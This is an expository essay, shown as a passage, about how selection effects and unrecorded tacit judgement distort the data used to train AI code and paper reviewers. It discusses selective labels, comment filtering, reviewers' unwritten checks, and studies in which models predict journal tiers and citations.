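Even if the FDA published every letter, readers would know why it rejected each drug but not whether the rejection was right, because nobody learns how a drug works in ordinary use if doctors can never prescribe it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation, in which a human decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

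Their main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court. Anyone training or testing a model to predict such failures therefore has outcomes only for released defendants. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that are not in the file. If two defendants have identical files and the judge releases only the one who seems reliable, the outcomes will make people with that file look safer than they are.

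Suppose code reviewers block most changes that delete customer records and merge only the few that were tested unusually well. The merged changes cause no trouble, so a model trained on later bug reports may treat deleting records as safe. Keeping the blocked changes in the archive would preserve the reviewers' objections, but there would still be no bug reports for those changes because they never ran.

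Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution, which they call contraction. It uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. In code review it could work like this:

1. Find the most lenient reviewer, who merges, say, 90 of 100 changes, and a stricter one who merges 70 of 100.
2. Have the model pick out the 20 changes it considers riskiest among the lenient reviewer's 90.
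3. Remove those 20, and count how many of the remaining 70 caused failures.
4. Compare that number with the failures among the strict reviewer's 70.

All the changes in this comparison have known outcomes. If the model's 70 changes caused fewer failures than the strict reviewer's, the model's selection was better. The method requires that both reviewers receive similar changes, ideally by random assignment, but many teams send the riskiest code to their most careful reviewer. The method also can't test the model on the ten changes that even the lenient reviewer blocked.

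### Disputes close to the line

Law has an older version of this problem, because most disputes never reach a judgment. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) argues that the disputes that do reach one are unrepresentative. Trials are expensive, so two sides who agree about the likely result do better to settle, and they usually agree when the facts fall clearly on one side of the legal standard. The cases left for trial are therefore mostly close ones, in which each side can reasonably expect to win. If both sides have the same amount at stake and are equally good at predicting the court, plaintiffs should win about half of these trials whether the law is strict or lenient, because the parties take the law into account when they decide whether to settle.

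In code review, authors may fix an obvious mistake as soon as someone points it out, and argue when the point is debatable. An archive that kept only comments with a long discussion would then contain mostly borderline cases. These could be very useful for finding where the standard lies, provided the archive also includes the code. But they wouldn't show which faults are common, and the share of arguments that reviewers won would be a poor measure of how strict they were.

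The main objection is that the two sides often have unequal information. If defendants know whether they were at fault and plaintiffs don't, defendants at fault tend to settle, which leaves mostly faultless ones at trial, so plaintiffs lose most trials. Steven Shavell made the general point in the title of a 1996 paper, *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee added in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is only partial in the standard models, so win rates still tend to move when the law changes.

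This objection weakens the prediction of 50% but not the warning that recorded disputes differ from the rest. It also means that correcting for the difference requires knowing who had which information. The author of a code change usually knows better than the reviewer why it was written that way. If authors mostly argue when they are right, an archive of arguments will make reviewers look less reliable than they are.

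Drug companies make a similar choice when they withdraw an application before the regulator can refuse it. In the European study, the withdrawn applications had a broader range of deficiencies than the refused ones, including more problems with manufacturing and procedure. Someone who studied failed applications only through formal refusals would therefore underestimate those problems.

### Merged code

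Collections of code reviews vary widely in what they keep. Heumüller and Ortmeier describe one from Apache Software Foundation projects with 35,640 pieces of changed code. Reviewers had rejected only 769 of them, about 2%, so a model that approved everything would be right 98% of the time. Another collection pairs code as first submitted with the version that reviewers finally accepted, so it excludes changes that were never accepted. Its builders also removed every piece of code longer than 100 tokens, which reduced the collection from about 240,000 pairs to about 22,000. Problems with the structure of long code can hardly appear in the remaining pairs.

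GA technologies also drew its rules only from merged changes. This probably does little harm to rules about names or limits, because authors normally fix such problems and then merge. It does more harm to objections that no revision can satisfy, such as that the company shouldn't build a feature at all, or that a change duplicates something another team maintains. The record leaves out such an objection if the author accepts it and abandons the change, but keeps it alongside the code it opposed if the team overrules the reviewer and merges.

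Heumüller and Ortmeier discuss another collection, in which every change had received a comment. A model trained on that collection to tell harsh comments from mild ones might perform differently in practice, where nobody knows in advance whether a change deserves a comment.

### What cleaning gains and loses

Developers who discard comments can argue that most of those comments were bad and that models improve without them, and Liu and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They had language models sort the comments in the collection by Li and colleagues, keeping those that clearly asked for an improvement and dropping vague remarks and questions such as "Why do we have this flag?" They trained the same reviewing model on the full set and on two cleaned sets, one filtered strictly by GPT-3.5 and the other more mildly by Llama 3. BLEU-4 in the table measures how many short word sequences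 a generated comment shares with the human one.

| | No filter | Milder filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 117,739 | 87,872 | 39,625 |
| BLEU-4, all test comments | 5.73 | 5.97 | 6.04 |
| BLEU-4, clear test comments only | 6.17 | 6.63 | 6.97 |
| Informativeness, out of 5 | 3.44 | 4.08 | 4.27 |
| Relevance to the code, out of 3 | 2.48 | 2.72 | 2.77 |

The strict filter removed two thirds of the training data, and the model still improved on every measure. Raters who did not know which model wrote each comment found its comments 24% more informative. Training on random samples of the same size as the cleaned sets did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from which comments remained.

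But the filters also threw away many good comments. Liu and colleagues had labelled 270 comments by hand, 172 as clear requests for an improvement and 98 as noisy. The strict filter kept only 63 of the clear ones, and more than half of the 196 comments it discarded were clear. The milder filter kept 146 of the 172 and still produced about three quarters of the gain in informativeness in the ratings above, though a rougher estimate for the whole test set put its share much lower.

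These measures would not reveal that a rare standard had disappeared, because each is an average over many comments and a requirement that reviewers seldom mention has almost no effect on it. Liu and colleagues also did not check whether the generated comments were correct, which would have required expert knowledge of each project. Their results show that a model trained on clear examples learns to write clear comments.

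A filter can also favour comments similar to those a model would write itself. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, had a language model judge each comment in the same collection, then dropped the irrelevant ones and rewrote the rest. A model trained on the result scored 46% higher on BLEU. Before judging a comment, the language model wrote its own ideal comment on the code and could use it as a reference. It might mark down a comment for raising something its own had left out, and such comments are the most valuable ones in the archive. The danger may be small, since the model's relevance scores agreed closely with those of two researchers on 100 comments, but a sample of that size would contain few unusual requirements.

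*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, acknowledges that rewriting every comment also had a drawback, because it made the collection uniform. It proposes leaving the good comments as they are. Uniform wording could hide how firmly the reviewer held each standard, since it could remove the difference between "maybe rename this" and "this must not ship".

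### Comments that authors acted on

A stricter test of a comment's worth is whether the author did anything about it. Atlassian, the company that runs the code-hosting service Bitbucket, uses this test to choose which comments its AI reviewer posts. It collected more than 53,000 of the AI's comments and recorded whether the author later changed the line each one referred to. It then trained a small language model to predict this from the comment's text alone, and the AI reviewer now posts only comments that the model scores highly enough. Authors change the line after 40% to 45% of posted comments.

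For human reviewers at Atlassian, the figure is about 45%. If a developer applied the same test to an archive of human comments, it would discard more than half of them. Some would deserve it, because the reviewer was wrong or only wanted to praise the code. But authors also leave a line unchanged after a correct comment, for several reasons:

- They fix the problem somewhere else, for instance by adding a missing test in another file.
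- They agree, but put off the work to a later change.
- They need to release the code that day, and the reviewer gives way.
- They abandon the whole change because the comment was right.

The test also has errors in the other direction, since an author may change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment.

Comments about easily fixed problems are the most likely to pass this filter. The team in the earlier example wrote 144 comments about names and six about missing authorisation checks. Suppose authors changed the line after 80% of the naming comments but after only two of the six authorisation comments, because they usually added the check in a shared part of the program. The filter would leave about 115 comments on naming and two on authorisation. Naming would then look 58 times as important as authorisation, compared with 24 times before.

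Atlassian's use of the filter is sensible for choosing which comments to post, because an AI reviewer that posts many comments nobody acts on will annoy its users. Developers who want to learn what reviewers require would do better to keep the ignored comments and record that the author didn't change the line, which could be evidence of how strictly the team applies a rule.

Atlassian also found that what authors act on varies between teams. It had trained the first version of its filter on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of code repositories. When it extended the AI reviewer to all its repositories, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to about 33%, and recovered only after Atlassian retrained the filter on comments from all of them.

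### Comments that outlive their rule

An archive also keeps comments after a team has dropped the rule behind them, just as NASA's lessons stayed in place when nobody rechecked them. A model that learns from these comments may keep applying the rule. Google's AutoCommenter kept applying an old rule on Python imports. The archive may contain hundreds of comments in favour of the old rule and none against it until someone writes the new rule down or reviewers start to enforce it.

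The usual way of testing models can hide this fault. Heumüller and Ortmeier warn of "temporal bias", a leak of information between training and test data. Successive versions of the same code resemble each other, so if developers split an archive at random, a model may train on a later version of the code it is tested on. Only one of the 24 studies in their survey addressed the problem explicitly. The remedy is to train on older changes and test on newer ones.

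Testing a model only on recent changes helps to expose both temporal bias and outdated rules, which are different problems. Suppose a team enforced a rule from 2016 to 2023, with 50 comments a year, and then dropped it. If developers set aside a random tenth of the archive for testing, about 40 of the 400 old comments will be in the test data, and the model will get credit for reproducing them. If they test only on changes from 2025, every comment the model makes about the dropped rule will count as a mistake.

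Deleting old comments is a cruder solution. A two-year limit would remove most of the obsolete rules from the training data, but also rules that still apply and seldom come up, such as a requirement that software handle 29 February correctly.

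## Checks that reviewers make and do not record

Even a complete archive of reviewer comments is an incomplete record of review, because reviewers do much of their work without writing anything. For example, a reviewer might wonder whether a new billing function handles 29 February, run it with that date, get the right answer and approve the change. The archive would then contain the approval but not the leap-year check.

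### Passed checks, missing grounds and unspoken skill

The leap-year test went unrecorded because the work passed. In other cases the reviewer records a verdict but not the reasons for it. Suppose a change makes a web page query the customer database every time it loads. The reviewer learns from the colleague who runs the database that it couldn't handle the extra load at the end of the month, and writes "Please cache this" (store the result and reuse it). The end-of-month problem appears in neither the code nor the comment, and reviewers may have accepted similar queries on quieter pages. An approval can leave out just as much, since a reviewer may write "looks good to me" after an hour of testing or ten seconds of reading.

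Reviewers also use skills that they can't fully put into words, such as judging whether code is easy to read. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes research in which people agreed significantly, though not overwhelmingly, on which code is readable. The researchers left the term undefined to capture people's intuitions, and they noted that there is no consensus on what makes code readable. Google nevertheless formally approves developers for this skill. According to another study the paper quotes, a developer is "granted readability" in a programming language once experienced reviewers are confident that the developer understands its style and best practices. A comment such as "this is hard to follow" records the reviewer's judgment but not how the reviewer reached it.

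These differences affect what an organisation could do about the gap. The reviewer could have described the leap-year test or the colleague's answer in one sentence, but describing what makes code readable might be impossible even with unlimited time.

### Knowing more than one can describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that people know things they "cannot tell". Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and may even have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. People recognise a friend at a glance, but any description they give of the face would fit millions of others. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. A textbook can list the symptoms of a disease, but students can't use the list until they have learned at the bedside what those symptoms look like.

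He attributed this to how attention works. Someone who attends to a whole, such as a face, relies on many details without attending to them. If they focus on one detail, they stop using it to perceive the whole, much as a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. An experienced reviewer who senses that a design is fragile may likewise be relying on signs they aren't consciously looking at.

Asking such a person for their criteria can produce wrong answers as well as incomplete ones. Polanyi describes an experiment in which people saw a series of nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked which they were. Polanyi thought such details could be discovered. Studies of movement can identify some of what cyclists do, but cyclists could ride before anyone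 had done those studies.

"Tacit knowledge" has since become a label for almost anything that people know and haven't written down. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three things that the term covers:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is unsaid for no deep reason. People may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what someone else needs to hear. They could state it, at least a bit at a time.
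- **Somatic tacit knowledge** depends on the human body, as in cycling. Collins thinks that people could in principle make it explicit.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** comes from taking part in a society or group. Collins sees no way to make it explicit at present, though he doesn't rule one out. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished product is acceptable.

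Reviewing code or papers involves little physical skill, so the useful distinction here is between knowledge that happened to go unstated and knowledge that is hard to put into words. The leap-year test and the warning about the database belong to the first group. How much untidiness a team will accept in an urgent repair is closer to the baker's judgement, because it depends on what the group finds tolerable, which can change without anyone announcing it.

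Collins adds that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them. In his early research, scientists learning to build a new type of laser needed contact with people who had the knowledge, even though much of it was relational and someone could have written it down. Similarly, if an archive doesn't explain why reviewers reject certain designs, the reason may be impossible to put into words, or nobody may have thought to give it. The second possibility is much more hopeful and probably common.

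A standard that nobody can state may still be learnable from enough examples of good and bad work, as Polanyi's medical students learn at the bedside. But that requires examples of reviewers' judgements, and their comments record only some of these.

### Watching reviewers at work

An archive can't show how many checks it lacks, so researchers have to sit with reviewers and watch. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) reports a study of this kind in the software tools department of a multinational company. The first author sat beside ten developers during 34 real reviews, which lasted almost 11 hours in total, and asked them to explain what they were doing as if to a new colleague. The researchers divided the transcripts into 1,159 passages, each about a paragraph long, and classified the question behind each one.

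About 27% of the passages concerned getting oriented, such as finding out who had written the change and why. The rest concerned understanding the code, judging it and deciding what to do next. In 13 of the 34 reviews, the reviewer voted without leaving a comment.

| What the reviewer left in the system | Reviews | Minutes | Passages of thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote and comments | 21 | 575 | 996 |
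| A vote only | 13 | 73 | 163 |

All 13 of those votes were approvals. An archive of comments would contain nothing from these reviews, although the reviewers voiced questions and judgements in 163 passages. Most of these reviews were short, though, and together they took up only 11% of the time. More of the unrecorded checking probably took place in the 21 reviews that did lead to comments, where reviewers had no reason to write down the doubts they resolved. In one passage, for example, a reviewer couldn't see why one piece of code received information about timeouts and another didn't, and traced the calls until the answer became clear.

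Reviewers often looked outside the review system for what they needed, in the issue tracker, team chat or documentation. They also used what they knew about the author. One reviewer saw that the author had been in charge of a testing framework for several years, and decided there was no need to nag them about tests. Another fully approved a small change partly because they trusted its author. Many also approved changes while asking for corrections, because they trusted the author to make the corrections properly without a second review. An approval at this company therefore doesn't always mean that the reviewer saw the final code.

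In the second study, *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers over video calls as they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues. Most had been reviewing for about ten years or more. The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000, though a generated file accounted for much of the largest one. The reviewers asked for revisions in 11 cases, commented without a verdict in nine and approved five. The share of approvals was lower than in the other study, perhaps because the researchers asked each participant to do a long review as well as a short one.

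Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found four depths of review:

- In a full review, the reviewer came to understand the whole change.
- A focused review covered certain aspects, such as the general logic or the reviewer's own area of expertise.
- A partial review covered only some sections, sometimes because the reviewer stopped early.
- In a shallow review, the reviewer relied on outside evidence, such as automated tests or the expertise of other reviewers.

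One reviewer explained that for a really big change, they trusted the automated tests to show that existing behaviour still worked. Reviewers tested the code themselves in only four of the 25 reviews. An approval looks the same in the outcome record whether the reviewer tested the code or relied on the automated tests.

Reviewers also compared the code with what they expected. One approved a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". These expectations came from earlier reviews, general engineering practice or conversations with the author, and some teams had agreed on the solution before anyone wrote the code. Reviewers sometimes also had an ideal solution in mind but didn't insist on it. One accepted a solution without agreeing that it was better, because it solved the problem and wouldn't create extra work later. A model would be wrong to treat that approved code as an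 example of what the reviewer considers best.

Neither study counts how many of the reviewers' checks ended up in written comments, so the share that an archive misses is still unknown. Both groups were small, and people may work more carefully than usual when they know they are being watched. One reviewer observed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues thought this had happened. Everyday approvals may therefore involve less checking than these studies suggest. Thinking aloud also captures only what reviewers can put into words while they work.

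Eye tracking avoids that last problem. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four files of human-written code, some of it labelled as the work of an AI tool. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. Yet participants as a group spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was more complex. These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can apply the same criteria more slowly. Participants' eyes also moved through both kinds of code in equally small steps, which the researchers took as a sign of equal thoroughness. Neither a description of the reviewers' criteria nor their comments would have shown the extra effort.

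### What experts leave out when they try to explain

Surgeons who teach an operation try to describe everything they do, which reviewers normally don't, and researchers have measured how much the surgeons leave out. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a method that takes an expert through a task in detailed interviews to draw out each step and decision.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed the surgeons, listed 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

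| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, but each left out more than half of the decisions. The omitted decisions included how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, which makes a skill so automatic that experts are no longer aware of its parts.

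*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. When they later described the procedure from memory, they covered 44% of the 46 items, and 66% after an interviewer prompted them. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, an article on medical training, gives a similar figure for clinicians who teach in general, who recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies.

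Each of the two surgical studies had only three teachers. There was no established list of correct steps for a colonoscopy, so the researchers compiled one from interviews with several surgeons, and an "omitted" step could be one that a particular surgeon doesn't use. The percentages also can't be transferred to code or papers, where more of the work is verbal and less is manual. But the surgeons were trying to explain everything, whereas a reviewer's comment only has to tell the author what to fix, so comments are unlikely to explain a reviewer's decisions more fully than these lessons explained a surgeon's.

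### Why a model learns to guess

Training examples can leave out the grounds for a reviewer's comment. Of the 383 training pairs that Centellas-Claros and colleagues examined, 61 had a comment that depended on information outside the lines of code supplied. If the sample is representative, nearly 19,000 examples in the whole training set have this problem.

In 14 of the 61 cases, the comment referred to code elsewhere in the same file. Another three referred to a different part of the change, an earlier comment and a broken web link. In the other 44, neither a model nor a human could have inferred the comment from the lines shown. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on such examples learns to guess a review instead of inferring it from the code.

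In an invented example, a function looks up a customer and returns nothing if the customer has closed their account. Code in another file determines whether closed accounts can reach the function. Reviewers see 100 changes that use the function and open the other file each time. They find a problem in 30 of the changes and write "Check for a missing customer here" on those. The lines that will be given to the model look the same in all 100 changes.

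| What the training set contains | What the model can learn |
|---|---|
| The 30 changes with a comment | Always write the comment, which is wrong for 70 of the 100 changes |
| All 100 changes | The comment is right 30% of the time, but not when |
| All 100 changes and the other file | Which changes need the comment |

Training rewards the model for predicting the comment whether or not the reason for it is visible. If the reason is missing, the model can at best learn how often the comment follows similar code. In a collection made only of commented changes, it always does. The reviewers made the same check 100 times, but the collection omits the 70 checks that found nothing wrong, so the model's predictions become far too confident. The resulting comments will sound sensible and will sometimes be correct, which makes the fault hard to notice.

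Filtering out such examples is difficult for the same reason. Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to identify the unsuitable pairs. The models did no better with both the code and the comment than with the comment alone. Newer models may do better, but no model can confirm that a comment was right if the evidence for it isn't in the example.

A better solution is to supply more context, such as the rest of the code, the earlier discussion and the project's conventions. AI reviewers that work as agents can already open other files. That should solve the problem in the example, provided the model infers from the code that it needs to look, since the comment doesn't mention the other file. Centellas-Claros and colleagues also suggest letting a model decline to comment or ask for information. That may be the only option when the grounds were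 never in a file, as with the colleague's warning about the database.

### Can general training supply the missing checks?

The case that a model can't learn unrecorded checks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checks that the work passes leave no trace in the archive.
2. A model learns an organisation's standard only from traces in the archive.
3. Therefore the model can't learn those checks.

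The conclusion follows, but both premises are too strong. A few comments on rare failures may reveal a requirement, and a model may detect a feature that all the approved work shares. The first premise is most likely to hold for a requirement that authors almost never break and that is hard to see in the finished work.

The second premise faces a more serious objection, because general training already supplies part of the standard. A language model doesn't need a company's comments to learn that February can have 29 days or that programs should close the files they open. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives some evidence that general training also covers problems reviewers don't write down. ChatGPT made an average of 7.21 comments per review, and some identified problems that the human reviewers had not reported.

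It is less clear how many of those extra comments were useful. The researchers considered sorting them into meaningful and not meaningful, but some were correct yet too generic to act on. They couldn't easily tell whether others were relevant, because they didn't work on the projects. ChatGPT could use general knowledge to suggest a possible check in each case, but that knowledge doesn't cover whether a given team cares about the result.

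The objection therefore succeeds for checks that are widely described in textbooks, style guides and public discussions. Even then, the model learns that a check exists but not how strictly a particular organisation applies it. The second premise has to be narrowed to the claim that a model learns what is particular to an organisation only from what that organisation gives it. The argument then still applies to unwritten local rules that authors seldom break.

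Human reviewers provide a rough comparison. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers could take up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. They arrive with general knowledge, so much of what they learn that year must be local. Some of it is the code, which a model can read far more quickly. The rest includes past decisions, the reasons for them and which colleague to ask. Even established team members can be unsure of local knowledge. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' own study, one reviewer questioned whether part of a program should connect directly to the database, and commented on it despite thinking the team might already do this elsewhere. A model trained on that comment could mistake the reviewer's doubt for a rule.

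General training can also make a model wrong about local rules. If a team departs from common practice for a good reason, and its authors all know to do so, reviewers do not need to mention it. A model that has learned only the common practice will then flag correct code.

General training helps even less with how much a reviewer should check before approving a change. This is part of the standard too, because an organisation may want someone to test every change to its billing system but accept a quick look at changes to an internal tool. Advice to review carefully is easy to find, but a model can't learn from it how much checking a particular change needs.

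Even in mathematics, which has unusually clear criteria for correctness, referees must decide how thoroughly to check a proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, a study by Greiffenhagen, draws on 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports. Mathematicians acknowledged that peer review doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, but valued it because it "adds a bit of certainty". How much certainty it adds presumably depends on how closely the referee read the proof. If the report only recommends publication, a reader can't tell whether the referee checked every line or only the main steps.

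A model that learns from approvals can't detect this difference either. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of changes from a trusted colleague after five minutes each, and 90% of changes from a newcomer after 50 minutes each. A model that approved every change without reading it would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time in both cases. It would also let through every fault that the reviewers had spent those 50 minutes looking for. Developers can tell an AI reviewer to run the tests and read every file, but they would have to choose those checks themselves, because the approvals don't show how much checking the organisation relied on.

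## Learning from decisions instead of comments

A reviewer who can't say why a design is fragile can still reject it. If experts' decisions follow standards they can't put into words, a model might learn those standards from the decisions alone. This is the best reply to the worry about tacit knowledge, and Gong and colleagues test it directly. They start from the observation that whole fields maintain stable rankings of journals even though individual reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance. An analysis of 48 studies put reviewers' agreement at 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues conclude that thousands of noisy decisions together preserve a standard that no single reviewer could write down.

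### Predicting a journal's tier

Gong and colleagues used journals from eight social sciences. In each field, experts sorted the journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then turned each published article into a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words covering the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. The model was instructed to leave out the results, the authors and the journal, to keep the authors' own terms, and not to make a weak idea sound better.

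For each field, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches, each labelled only with its journal's tier. The test pitches came from articles that appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
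| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning helped every model in every field, by 35 percentage points on average. The models were also more confident when they were right, averaging 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using them to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to people.

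### Were the experts doing the same task?

Management is the only field with a human comparison. The researchers recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight of the 120 test pitches, an average of 3.2 ratings per pitch. The average expert chose the right tier 36.2% of the time. The majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches with a clear winner, and the other 31 pitches were ties. Eleven leading models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 59.2% on all 120 pitches.

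A panel with more than three votes per pitch might not have done much better. In the same study, 174 junior researchers gave 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was right for 40.8% of the 103 pitches without a tie.

A more serious problem is that the survey asked the experts how good each idea was, while the fine-tuned models predicted where it had appeared. The models had learned to do this from 4,479 labelled examples, and the experts had no such practice. The experts agreed moderately on which ideas were better but hardly at all on which tier an idea belonged to. The general models had similar trouble with the boundaries between tiers, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier.

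In another test, Gong and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two pitches from different tiers, which doesn't require knowing where the boundaries between tiers lie. GPT-4.1, an older general model, chose correctly in 76.0% of 300 pairs without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it; guessing would give 50%. Since a general model could already rank ideas fairly well, much of the large gain in the four-tier test probably came from learning where each field sets those boundaries. They are part of a field's standard that reviewers seldom state in comments, but scientific judgement involves more than knowing them.

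The experts also recognised things that the models missed. On the 89 pitches with a clear expert vote, the experts, a pair of fine-tuned models, or both gave the right answer 77.5% of the time, well above what either achieved alone. Nobody could use that combination directly, because it requires knowing in advance which to believe.

### Quality or topic

A journal's tier is only a proxy for the quality of an idea, and a pitch's subject or type of article may predict the tier too. Many lower-tier journals specialise in one subject. In psychology, the field with the highest accuracy, the fair tier includes journals about happiness, ageing and community psychology, and the limited tier includes journals about religion, ecology and infancy. Two of the four journals in the exceptional tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research. A model could therefore predict the tier of many psychology pitches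 without judging the idea.

The economics results also suggest that the model recognised some tiers by subject rather than quality. The best model found 74% of the papers in the fair tier, and when it chose that tier it was right 97% of the time. Middle tiers should be the hardest to recognise by quality, since their papers can be mistaken for better or worse ones. But the fair tier in economics includes journals for health economics, population economics and economic history, which are easy to recognise by subject. The model found only 46% of the papers from the top five journals, which cover the whole field. In management, where subject separates the tiers less neatly, the model was right only 46% of the time when it chose the fair tier. The management result is therefore probably better evidence of judgement than the more impressive psychology result.

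The pitches also contain other clues. The main text says the researchers removed the methods, but they asked the extracting model to include the approach, and both published examples keep the study design. One describes an experiment that compares gaming with volleyball on job applicants' résumés. If top journals prefer certain designs, a model can learn that preference. The preference may be part of the standard, but it isn't a judgement of the idea alone.

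Gong and colleagues offer several arguments against surface cues:

- Three different models all improved and found broadly the same fields easy or hard. But three models could also find the same link between subject and tier.
- General models stayed near chance, although they had probably read about journal rankings in training. But the instructions asked them to judge an idea's contribution, so they had little reason to use its subject as a clue. A separate prompt that named lists of leading journals did lead models to match pitches to journals by subject and style, and it still didn't close the gap. This is better evidence, though general lists say little about the 19 journals in the management data.
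- Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still reached 49.2% on management pitches cut to between 40 and 60 words, compared with 55.0% on full ones. This is good evidence that it didn't depend on the wording, but a short pitch still states its subject. A smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it probably did depend on the wording.
- A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 reached 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. Journals keep their subjects for decades, so a model that relied on subject would also survive the gap. The older model did choose "exceptional" about 50% too often, which suggests that the bar has risen.

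Models trained only on management averaged between 32% and 38% in the other seven fields, so most of what they had learned was specific to management. A stricter test would compare pitches on the same subject from different tiers.

### Ideas that no journal published

Every idea in these data was published somewhere, so even those in the limited tier satisfied some journal's reviewers. The data contain no ideas that every journal turned down. This is the selective-labels problem again, and adding more published articles wouldn't fix it. A model used to screen new ideas would have to put even a hopeless one in one of the four tiers.

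The label also reflects both the editors' decision and the author's choice of where to submit. A paper in a fair journal may have been rejected by three better ones, or its author may never have tried them. And the pitch describes the article after review and revision. If a top journal's reviewers made the authors sharpen their theory, the pitch will contain the sharper version, and the model may learn to recognise the effects of that journal's review as well as the reasons for acceptance.

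### Citations as decisions

Citations come from a much larger group of people, since every researcher who writes a paper chooses what to cite. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from a public preprint server. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar time, but one had many more citations. In training, a model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for choosing the more cited paper. Preprints do not need a journal's acceptance, so this collection can include work that journals rejected.

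After training, the best model was right for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7%. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the better paper with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would give 25%. But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, reached 81.6%. As with the pairs of management pitches, a strong general model could already tell which of two works a field would value more.

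Tong and colleagues controlled for topic more directly than Gong and colleagues did. They made 245 test pairs of papers on very similar topics, and another 541 in which both were linked to the same computer scientist. Training still improved their two main models by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so subject and reputation can't explain all of the gain. The trained model also predicted which of two ICLR submissions had received higher review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%, although it had learned only from citations. Reviewers and later readers therefore seem to value some of the same things.

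Citations have faults too. Gong and colleagues object that they take years to accumulate, depend on the prestige of the journal and the author's contacts, and aren't available to a reviewer at the time of the decision. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Citations also reflect a paper's usefulness to later authors, which can differ from its soundness. A paper with a flawed experiment may be cited very often because its dataset is convenient.

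The two studies got different results from training models to reason. When Gong and colleagues trained models to reason before choosing a tier, accuracy was only 40.3%, lower than that of every model that just learned the labels. They take this to mean that the judgement is tacit and hard to break into steps. But Tong and colleagues succeeded in training models to reason about pairs of papers, using far more data. Perhaps people can reason about which of two papers is better but not about where a tier begins. It would also be hard to work out from merit alone that papers on happiness tend to appear in the third tier.

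### Inferring steps from experts' replies

A model that only predicts decisions is of limited use to a new reviewer learning what to look for. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to turn experts' behaviour into advice. They used conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert said they would have given. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote down the steps that experts seemed to follow.

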